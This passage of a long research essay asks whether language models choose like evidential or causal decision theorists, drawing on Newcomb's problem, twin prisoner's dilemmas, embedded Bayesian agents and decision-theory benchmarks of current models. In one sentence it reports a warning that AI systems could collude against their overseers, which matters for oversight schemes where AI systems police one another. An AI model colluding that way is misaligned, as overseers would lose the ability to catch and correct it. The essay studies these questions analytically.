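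Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and relate it to in-context learning, since in both cases the model continues its context in the most likely way. In Bayesian terms, θ would include how careful the writer is, and past mistakes would be evidence that the writer is careless. In the experiment, models were sensitive to errors in their own turns, but there was no condition in which the same wrong answers came from somebody else, so we can't conclude that models confuse their own turns with outside evidence.

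The evidence from more realistic conversations is mixed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on their past responses, so errors, invented facts and quirks of style spread to later turns. In one example, a model wrote correct plotting code only after the researchers removed its previous reply. They also found that 36.4% of turns in real conversations depend little on what came before, so dropping earlier replies would often do no harm.

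*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models that saw either their own earlier answers or the true ones. Averaged over all prompts, seeing the true answers didn't significantly change the main measure, which was how closely the models' answers overlapped with the reference. With one very detailed prompt, it helped all nine models. When they saw their own answers instead, their similarity to the reference fell within the first ten turns and never recovered. But the true answers also contain correct information and the expected wording, so their benefit can't be attributed solely to preventing self-delusion. A separate rating of how free the answers were from invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4 when the models saw the true answers.

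Earlier errors did not affect one group of models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task more than to produce a likely continuation. Or the model may work out each turn afresh, since its earlier reasoning is no longer in the context and its new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason in this way, which favors the second explanation.

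The first explanation is closer to Douglas and colleagues' theory, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own actions and their results. They expect such training to reduce self-delusion in chat models as a side effect, but they tested retraining only on padlock and tic-tac-toe tasks. A direct test would show a language model the same action and result twice, once as its own guess and once as an informed expert's choice, and check whether its forecasts differ by the factor P(a | θ).

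## The argument from Bayesian conditioning to evidential decision theory

A model that treats its own actions as evidence when it forecasts may also do so when it chooses. It would then follow evidential decision theory without anyone having designed it to. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The model's forecasts approximate the posterior predictive over whole sequences of actions and observations.
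2. Its own actions enter the context as ordinary tokens, so they count as evidence about θ like everything else.
3. It chooses by comparing the outcomes it predicts after each available action.
4. Some hidden variable links its action to an outcome that the action doesn't cause.

Together, the first three premises imply that the model values each action by P(o | a), as EDT does. The last premise is needed because, without such a variable, EDT and CDT recommend the same action. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can fail.

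### Evidential and causal choice over many steps

The definitions of EDT and CDT given earlier cover a single choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended them to agents that act repeatedly. Write h for the history so far and θ for the hidden state. The value of an action is the utility of the next observation plus the value of what follows:

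V(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | …) · [u(o) + V(h′)]

Here h′ is the history with a and o added, and V(h′) is the value of continuing from there. The theories differ in the probability they use for the next observation.

Action-evidential: P(o | h, a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, h, a) P(θ | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(o | h, π) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, h, π) P(θ | h, π)

Causal: P(o | h, do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, h, a) P(θ | h)

The symbol π stands for the agent's whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues proved that intervening on the whole plan gives the same forecast as intervening on the next action, because interventions provide no evidence about θ, so there is no separate policy-causal theory.

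The two evidential theories disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite. Suppose the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent knows from the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, treats this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count that evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

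Another example adds a contract to Newcomb's problem. The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it is offered the contract before the predictor makes its prediction, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
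| Newcomb with contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten with doctor | See doctor, don't pet | Skip doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how well its followers do. CDT's followers do poorly in Newcomb's problem and those of both forms of EDT do poorly in the kitten problem, so they regard neither theory as the final answer.

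A language model that forecasts what would follow a candidate action comes closest to the action-evidential formula, because each forecast depends only on earlier tokens. If the model writes out a plan first, the plan also becomes evidence, which brings the model closer to the policy-evidential version.

Counting past actions as evidence isn't enough to make an agent evidential, because the causal formula uses P(θ | h), and h includes the agent's own earlier actions. In the five-armed bandit, an agent that used this formula with beliefs learned from the expert's records would still become more confident in arm 3 after a losing pull. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter.

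EDT and CDT differ in how they treat the action under consideration. The argument is strong largely because a sequence model can consider an action only by appending it to the context, where it looks like any past action. To apply the causal formula, the model would have to keep P(θ | h) fixed while a varied, and there is no way to request this in an ordinary prompt.

### Agents that are part of their own world model

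*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that choose in this way. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. The theory's embedded Bayesian agents instead have beliefs about universes. Each universe is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will do and observe, and it may contain other agents.

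Write λ for a universe, w(λ) for its probability, and ρ for the average forecast of all universes, weighted by w. The agent updates its beliefs once after acting and again after observing the result:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, o) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(o | h, a) / ρ(o | h, a)

A standard agent updates its beliefs about the environment only on observations. The embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward when ρ(o | h, a) is used to predict the observation after each action. This is the action-evidential formula with universes in place of hidden states.

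Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential form. It allows kinds of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it suits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. The second reason is practical and doesn't show that evidential choice is rational.

They later add a more principled reason. An intervention represents an action that comes from outside the system, but an embedded agent's decision is part of the universe it is modeling. Treating that decision as an outside force would discard evidence. A defender of CDT can reply that an intervention is only a way of isolating an action's effects and doesn't imply that agents stand outside the physical world.

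The extra update matters only if the agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are connected. Suppose the probability of every universe is just the probability of its policy times the probability of its environment. Meulemans and colleagues proved that an embedded agent with such beliefs behaves exactly like a standard one. They measure the connection in a given universe by

log [ w(λ) / (w(policy) · w(environment)) ]

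which is zero for every universe when the two are independent.

They argue that a connection is normal because agents often have a common origin, as when two AI systems share a base model, or arrive at the same solution to the same problem. Favoring simpler universes also favors a connection, because the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler universes more weight, always connects policies with environments. The theorem guarantees that some pairs are very strongly connected, but it doesn't give the strength of the connection for any particular pair. It also concerns idealized agents that no computer could run.

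Whether a choice counts as evidential or causal also depends on how we describe the agent. A standard agent certain that its environment produces each observation with probability ρ(o | h, a) would behave exactly like the embedded agent. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about hidden states. If a modeler moves all the uncertainty out of θ and into chance, EDT's recommendations stay the same and CDT's change to match them. Behavior can therefore show that a model acts on P(o | h, a), but to call its choices evidential we also need to know the causal structure of its situation.

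### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and an exact copy of it each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the twin makes the same choice. Under EDT,

V(cooperate) = 3p

V(defect) = 5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

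so EDT cooperates when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 71%. Under CDT, the twin cooperates with some fixed probability q whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q.

An embedded agent derives p from its beliefs about universes. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely. In the first, the agent and its twin each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Within each universe the two choices are independent. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the twin cooperates with probability 0.18. The expected payoff is 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

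Now suppose the agent's policy and the other player's are independent, so that all four combinations of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely. The agent's choice then provides no information about the other player, who cooperates half the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting has one of 3, so the agent defects.

The agents don't have to know in advance that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated game in which each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to cooperate in order to influence later ones. Each begins with a probability α that the other player is an identical copy. Otherwise, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior would defect k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection,

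P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α) mₖ)

The agents cooperate once this probability exceeds one half. That threshold follows from the payoffs, which are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects.

Suppose α is 0.2 and mₖ is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds. As the agents infer their similarity in context, the probability of facing a copy rises from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, so both begin to cooperate in the fourth round and never stop. This result depends on the prior. If a quarter or more of the prior's weight is on policies that always defect against a defector, the probability never exceeds one half and the agents defect forever.

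This argument doesn't require the forecasts to be exactly Bayesian. With the original payoffs, p only has to be on the correct side of 5/7, so a model that updates crudely could still make the evidential choice. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that real models are far from their ideal, which performs exact inference over a single continuous lifetime. Engineers train foundation models by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes, and making such models approximate Bayesian prediction reliably in a changing world is an open problem.

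Cooperating with a twin doesn't prove that an agent follows EDT either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the causal answer depends on what an intervention changes. If it changes only how this agent's source code compiles, the twin's policy stays the same and the agent should defect. If it changes what the code compiles to everywhere, the twin's policy changes too and the agent should cooperate. Functional decision theory uses the second kind of intervention, so the agent chooses how all instances of its decision procedure should behave. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that systems following either theory could collude against their overseers, which is a concern for safety proposals that rely on AI systems policing one another.

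### Predicting an action and choosing one

An ordinary language model samples the next token from its forecast of what comes next, rather than choosing by comparing outcomes. This forecast corresponds to ρ(a | h) in the embedded agent. The embedded best response uses only ρ(o | h, a), not ρ(a | h), so two systems with the same ρ can act differently. In the example with two universes, a pure predictor cooperates half the time, while the embedded agent always cooperates.

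A pure predictor tends to reproduce the choices in its training text. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% of philosophers favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favored taking one. A model trained to predict those answers would take both boxes more often than one box, without applying either causal or evidential decision theory.

One could reply that a program can add the missing comparison by carrying out whichever action has the best forecast, as in the EDT agent described earlier. The premise about comparing outcomes is then true of the combined system, though not of the model alone.

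A model can also compare outcomes in words when it reasons before acting. But what it writes needn't follow its conditional forecasts, so this supports the argument less than it seems to. The training text includes arguments for both evidential and causal decision theory. A model might forecast that people who take one box get rich, write that its choice can't affect what is already in the box, and take both boxes.

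Reinforcement learning can make rewarded actions more likely without forecasting anything. The more practical agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe are in between, because they compare outcomes for a fixed number of steps and assume that afterwards they will act as ρ(a | h) predicts.

### On-policy data and the tickle defense

Who took the actions in the training data determines whether a model's forecast for a candidate action is evidential or causal. In the bandit example, the two forecasts were 33% and 8%.

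When the training data comes from the model's own actions (on-policy data), P(θ | h, a) equals P(θ | h), so the action-evidential and causal formulas give the same forecast. A model trained this way could follow EDT in every decision about its environment and make the same choices as it would under CDT.

Defenders of EDT have long made a similar point about people, called the tickle defense. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a well-known version in the early 1980s. In the smoking example, the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. Someone who notices this desire (the "tickle") already has the evidence about the gene, so smoking adds nothing to it.

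Suppose 80% of people with the desire get cancer whether or not they smoke. With the earlier utilities, smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 8 = −7 for a person who feels the desire, and abstaining has −8. EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does. Without knowledge of the desire, the expected utilities under EDT were −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so it recommended abstaining.

For a model trained on its own actions, the context plays the role of the tickle. The tickle defense is more secure for such a model than for people, who can be wrong about their own desires, because only the context, the model's weights and random sampling affect what the model writes.

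The weights are the exception that matters for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the twin has the same ones. Suppose two copies of a model play 10,000 games, sampling their choices separately from one fixed policy that cooperates 70% of the time. The twin then cooperates in about 70% of games, whether the model cooperates or defects. A network trained on these games would learn that its choice is no evidence about the twin's. EDT would then value cooperating at 2.1 and defecting at 5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.8, so it would defect.

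The correlation returns if the data mixes games from different versions of the policy. Suppose half the games come from an early version that cooperates 90% of the time and half from a later one that cooperates 10% of the time. The twins then match in 82% of games, as in the example with two universes. A network that couldn't infer from the context which version was playing would learn to treat its own choice as evidence of its twin's. Many reinforcement-learning methods reuse data from earlier versions of the policy, so this could happen.

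On-policy training also leaves the correlation in place if the copies don't sample separately. Two copies that always pick the most probable token will match whenever their contexts are identical. A network that cooperates in some situations and defects in others could then learn the general rule that its twin does whatever it does. The correlation also remains with a predictor that can foresee the exact token the model will sample.

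### Uncertainty about oneself

An agent that is certain of its own policy learns nothing about its twin from one sampled action. In the 70% example, the agent already knows how likely the twin is to cooperate, and its own choice is just one more random draw. It can make the evidential choice only if it is uncertain what kind of agent it is.

A different problem arises when an agent is certain of its own deterministic policy. If it is sure it will cooperate, it assigns defection zero probability, so its forecast of what follows defection is undefined (0/0). Everitt et al. and Meulemans et al. both avoid this by requiring the agent to give every action nonzero probability.

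Meulemans and colleagues also define forecasts for a fully certain agent by taking a limit. Suppose an agent believes that it and its twin will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain that it will cooperate but still expects its twin to defect if it defects, so cooperation is its best response.

But we could instead assign the ε to the case in which the agent defects and its twin cooperates. The limit for actual play is the same, but the agent now expects 5 from defecting and only 3 from cooperating. While both keep cooperating, they cannot learn from what they observe which of these beliefs about defection is right.

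Meulemans and colleagues proved more generally that any deterministic policy is an embedded best response under some beliefs. The agent only has to believe that any departure from the policy would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Because it never departs from the policy, it never finds out that this belief is wrong.

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a transformer can condition on any action without dividing by zero. But training barely constrains its forecasts of what follows actions it almost never takes, and the evidential comparison relies on these forecasts.

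A defender of the argument can reply that language models probably are uncertain about themselves. A model has no description of its own policy, and it predicts its next action from the context the same way it predicts anyone else's. Even an agent that could read its source code might not know what the code will do. MacDermott and colleagues include this uncertainty in their version of the dilemma, where the agent can find out what its policy does only by deciding.

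The tickle defense is a problem for this reply. If an agent can sense which way it is leaning, the leaning is its evidence about the twin, and the final choice may add very little. EDT would then recommend defecting against a twin and, for the same reason, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells accepted this conclusion about Newcomb's problem, but it is a reason to doubt that AI systems will make distinctively evidential choices.

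A model that reasons in writing shows which action it is leaning toward. Suppose it has written that it will cooperate, and it now forecasts that its twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 whichever action it takes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so a comparison at the end of the reasoning favors defecting, even if one at the beginning would have favored cooperating. The defender can answer that the twin has written the same thing and faces the same temptation, so giving in is evidence that the twin will give in too. Whether that evidence is strong enough to favor cooperating depends on how uncertain the model still is about its last step.

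### An experiment on cooperation between learning agents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks, not transformers, to play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The team included several of the researchers behind the theory of embedded agents.

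Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen strategies. A simple player's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they were facing and had to work it out during the game.

Weis and colleagues compared two learning methods. Their own method, predictive policy improvement, is a practical approximation of an embedded Bayesian agent. A single network predicts actions, observations and rewards. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, then adjusts the network's forecast of its own action:

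π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β Q(h, a))

Q is the average simulated reward after the action. β was 0.01, so a difference of 10 points in Q changed the odds of an action by only about 11%. After each phase of play, the researchers retrained the network on all the games so far. This agent does compare predicted outcomes conditional on each action, and its training data includes games played by different versions of its policy.

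The other method was advantage actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm. It makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected, and it doesn't predict what the other player will do.

Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents. The researchers then told the agents at the start of each game who the opponent was. In a separate test, they instead removed the simple players, so the agents trained only against each other. Each change led to mutual defection under both learning methods.

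Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual shaping, which they tested in stages. An agent trained only against simple players learned to identify its opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering it toward cooperation while taking a larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect.

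The explanation fits the model-free agents less well. Two model-free extorting agents at first moved toward cooperation, but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

Mutual shaping is causal. An agent's action in round 10 affects its opponent's action in round 11, so a CDT agent would have the same reason to cooperate. The model-free agents also learned to cooperate without forecasting the consequences of each action. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agents reason evidentially, even though one of the methods came from an evidential theory.

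The two changes that led to defection also count somewhat against an evidential explanation. The agents that defected had trained only with other learning agents or knew that they were facing one, so they had the best grounds for treating their own choice as evidence about the other agent's. These results are only suggestive, because the two learning agents had separate weights and may have been too different for one's choice to be useful evidence about the other's.

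Weis and colleagues also proved that if their predictive agents come to forecast actual play perfectly, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. But the proof assumes that agents expect the lowest possible reward after any action they never take. That assumption would also make mutual defection an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't explain why the agents cooperated.

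A single round against a copy would be a better test, because there would be no later rounds to influence. Researchers could also vary the probability that the copy makes the same choice. With the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, an EDT agent would switch from defecting to cooperating once this probability exceeded 5/7, while a CDT agent would always defect.

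## What the optimizer and retrieval accounts predict about choice

The argument for evidential choice assumes that a model forecasts by Bayes' rule and compares the outcomes of its options. On the optimizer account, the forward pass might instead use the context to estimate each action's reward. On the retrieval account, the model might give the answer that usually follows such a question in its training text. Both kinds of model must still choose an option in Newcomb's problem, but neither needs a view about causes and evidence to do so.

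### A value learner in Newcomb's problem

Small transformers can learn to run temporal-difference learning in the forward pass, but in the experiments that showed this, they only evaluated a fixed policy. An agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with a small probability ε it chooses at random. A softmax agent takes actions with higher estimated values more often, and favors them more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls.

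*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what reinforcement learning agents learn when rewards depend on the agent's policy (the probability with which it takes each action) as well as on the action itself. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, so the car's record will probably favor careful driving. But once all cars of that type always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut them off, and careful driving loses some of its advantage.

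Their version of Newcomb's problem has 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not the result of its random draw. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

two boxes: 5 + 10p

whole policy: p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One box | Two boxes | Whole policy |
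|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking two boxes is worth 5 more than taking one in every row, so the learner keeps shifting toward two-boxing, and each shift lowers its earnings. It ends up earning 5 per round when it could have earned 10 by one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues proved that a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best for an agent following that policy. If the learner converged to a policy that sometimes took a worse action, its estimates would approach the true values under that policy. The better action would then have the higher estimate, and the learner would move away from the policy. The proof requires that the agent almost always takes the action it estimates to be best in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate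 if its policy converges. The proof holds whether the estimates come from a lookup table or a neural network.

In this Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Against a twin that follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets this condition. The learner therefore ends up doing what CDT recommends, although it has no model of causes. This happens because the predictor responds to the policy, not to the particular action drawn from it, so comparing two actions under one policy holds the prediction fixed, as an intervention would.

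A value learner may also fail to converge. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a traveler can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveler will be. If avoiding Death is worth 10 and the traveler stays with probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p. Whichever city the traveler favors becomes the worse choice, so only an even split is ratifiable. An ε-greedy agent always favors one city, so it can never converge.

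Softmax agents can learn to randomize. When Bell and colleagues gave them a reward of 5 for going to Aleppo even if Death was there, the agents reliably learned to go there two thirds of the time, which is both ratifiable and optimal, provided the temperature fell slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1, ε-greedy agents kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that these agents never settle.

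### What the predictor responds to

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some accuracy q. The opaque box is then full with probability q if the agent takes one box and 1 − q if it takes both. With the same amounts in the boxes, the average rewards are

one box: 10q

two boxes: 5q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 10q

One box pays more when q exceeds 0.75. At an accuracy of 90%, one box has paid 9 on average and two boxes 6, so a learner that repeats what paid will take one box. (The threshold was only 50.05% with the usual payoffs because there the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one, and here only twice as much.)

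Decision theories are hard to test against each other because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) argues that an agent can still follow a simple rule, sometimes called the law of effect: in a Newcomb-like problem, take the action that was followed by high rewards in similar problems. The average reward that followed action a estimates Σ P(o | a) U(o), the value that evidential decision theory (EDT) gives to a. Oesterheld calls this result trivial to prove but notes that people often find it surprising.

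A two-boxer can accept the result and still object, as before, that every one-boxer would have had more by taking both boxes.

The two calculations are consistent. When an agent knows its own policy, EDT also recommends two-boxing against a policy predictor, just as it recommends defecting against a twin. The learner uses the same rule in both calculations, but its action is evidence about the box in only one. Bell and colleagues consider the policy predictor more realistic for AI, because someone with a system's source code could work out its probabilities but might not be able to predict a particular random draw.

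The agent's choice also depends on whether it explores. Suppose an agent always takes one box and earns 10. If its old estimate for two boxes is 6, it will never correct that estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy weakly ratifiable if the actions the agent actually takes are all equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. But if the agent explores 1% of the time, it will earn about 15 when it tries two boxes, and it will switch to two-boxing.

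An agent can also explore by trying whole policies. If it commits to one-boxing for several rounds, then to two-boxing for several more, and compares the rewards, it finds that one-boxing earns 10 per round and two-boxing earns 5, so it takes one box, even with a policy predictor. Bell and colleagues point out that earlier results in favor of evidential choice concern learners of this kind, which assign values to whatever they choose, while the agents in their own paper choose policies but assign values to actions. As an alternative, they suggest estimating reward as a function of the policy.

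*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that evaluates policies by their worst-case expected reward. The agent chose the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation covers only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes.

A learner that runs inside a forward pass has only a limited context, while the theorem about ratifiable policies concerns the long run. Suppose the context holds 100 rounds in which the agent took one box 90% of the time and 100 in which it did so 10% of the time, all with a policy predictor. Most of the one-boxing happened when the box was usually full:

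average for one box: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

average for two boxes: 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8

A learner that pools all the rounds would take one box, even though taking two was worth 5 more in each half of the record. If it then takes one box 90% of the time, its average payoff for two boxes rises each time it explores by taking two. But that average needs about 400 more rounds to overtake the average for one box, and the context may be full by then.

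The optimizer account therefore doesn't imply a decision theory until we specify what the predictor responds to and how the agent explores. This applies both to temporal-difference learning and to an optimizer that fits rewards to actions by gradient descent on squared error, because both estimate the average reward that followed each action.

### Imitating a learner or an expert

Researchers can also train a transformer to behave like a learning algorithm without specifying the steps of its forward pass. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022. The transformer learns to predict the actions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm from records of that algorithm at work on many separate tasks. On a new task, the transformer then improves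 over time as the algorithm would, while its weights stay fixed.

A successful imitator copies the algorithm's choices as well as its skill. If the algorithm was a value learner playing against a policy predictor, its record shows it gradually switching from taking one box to taking two while its reward falls. A transformer that predicts this record well will reproduce the switch. But if the transformer sees the algorithm's full history, it has no reason to treat its own actions as evidence about the task, because the algorithm had no private information.

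Lee and colleagues used a different target. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer sees a record of actions and rewards from an unknown task and learns to predict the best action for that task, which the trainers know. Let D be the record. By the argument from log-loss, the ideal prediction is

P(a is best | D) = Σ P(θ | D), summed over the tasks θ in which a is best

Drawing an action from this prediction is posterior sampling, the general form of the Thompson sampling described earlier. The transformer can do this without representing separate tasks, because it only has to get the probability of each action right.

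In tests on bandits with five arms, whose average payouts were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the transformer did about as well over 500 pulls as Thompson sampling and another leading method, although nobody had trained it to explore. It could also outperform the algorithm that generated its data. In another experiment, the arms' payouts followed a hidden linear rule, and the data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the rule. The transformer still learned to use the rule because it was trained to predict the best actions rather than the recorded ones.

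In the five-armed experiments, the trainers chose the recorded actions at random, without regard to which arm was best. The factor P(a | θ) therefore cancels, and the model can learn to interpret its own pulls correctly. Lee and colleagues also allow for records of an expert's demonstrations, and with those, self-delusion could return once the model started pulling arms itself.

In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the trainers count as the best action. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, and the trainers label actions by their average reward. Taking one box is then labeled best if the predictor is 90% accurate, and taking both if it is 60% accurate. If the model takes one box and finds it full, the probability that the predictor is 90% accurate rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A posterior sampler then takes one box 60% of the time. An EDT agent with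 the same beliefs would always take one box, because the expected accuracy is 0.78.

A trainer who followed CDT would label taking both boxes as best in both cases, so the model would learn to take both every time. Lee and colleagues suggest that trainers who don't know the best action find it by running a standard learning algorithm on each task. In a game against a policy predictor, this method would usually label taking both boxes as best.

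Human ratings raise a similar issue. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, considers an agent whose overseer calculates the expected utility of its action and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the agent's behavior depends on the situation. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who follows CDT and scores the choice before anyone opens the boxes would give two-boxing the higher score. An agent whose only goal is a high score would learn to take both boxes, whatever its own decision theory.

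### Answers from the training text

If a language model works by retrieval, its answer depends on which familiar text the problem resembles. A prompt that names Newcomb's problem should produce a stock answer and the stock argument for it, but the same problem worded differently might produce a different answer.

The informal test *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* asked seven models that were current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, about Newcomb's problem by name. All of them took one box, whereas the most common answer in a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the post was two-boxing, at about 39%. The post suggests that one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online, that human raters may prefer it, or that it may be right.

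The test then replaced the million dollars with $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one box is worth 0.99 × 1,001 = $991 under EDT, and two boxes are worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = $1,010. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated nearly the same values and still took one box. It looks more like Grok recalled a conclusion than compared outcomes, though it may also have been following a theory other than EDT. The other models' answers are harder to interpret, because the question didn't state the predictor's accuracy, and EDT still favors one box if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

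In the test, every model that answered the smoking problem chose to smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but an EDT agent that accepts the tickle defense of smoking might also do both. The models could equally have given a separate stock answer to each problem. The test used single conversations, and small changes of wording altered the models' stated confidence.

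The wording of a problem may matter more than its structure. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less often than they took one box, although the two problems have a similar structure.

Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a larger test, DTBench, in 2024 to study how models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box. In the 2024 study, models that answered more of the factual questions correctly were also more likely to favor one-boxing.

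In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the factual questions correctly. Most of the questions were original, so memorized answers can't easily explain this score. The model must at least have general procedures for applying the theories to new cases. But it could work out what EDT recommends and still choose differently.

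The attitude questions are more relevant, but some also measure other things. Cooper, who worked on the benchmark, gives the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will produce an agent more in line with CDT than with EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts that as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

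Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a disguised version of the smoking problem, although Cooper notes that both FDT and EDT with the tickle defense recommend the equivalent of smoking in this version. Opus 4.5 had chosen to smoke in the informal test, where the problem had its usual name. The retrieval account predicts this kind of difference, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one question and two different models.

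### Training that changes the answer

Training can also change which answer a model gives. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in Weis and colleagues' games. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

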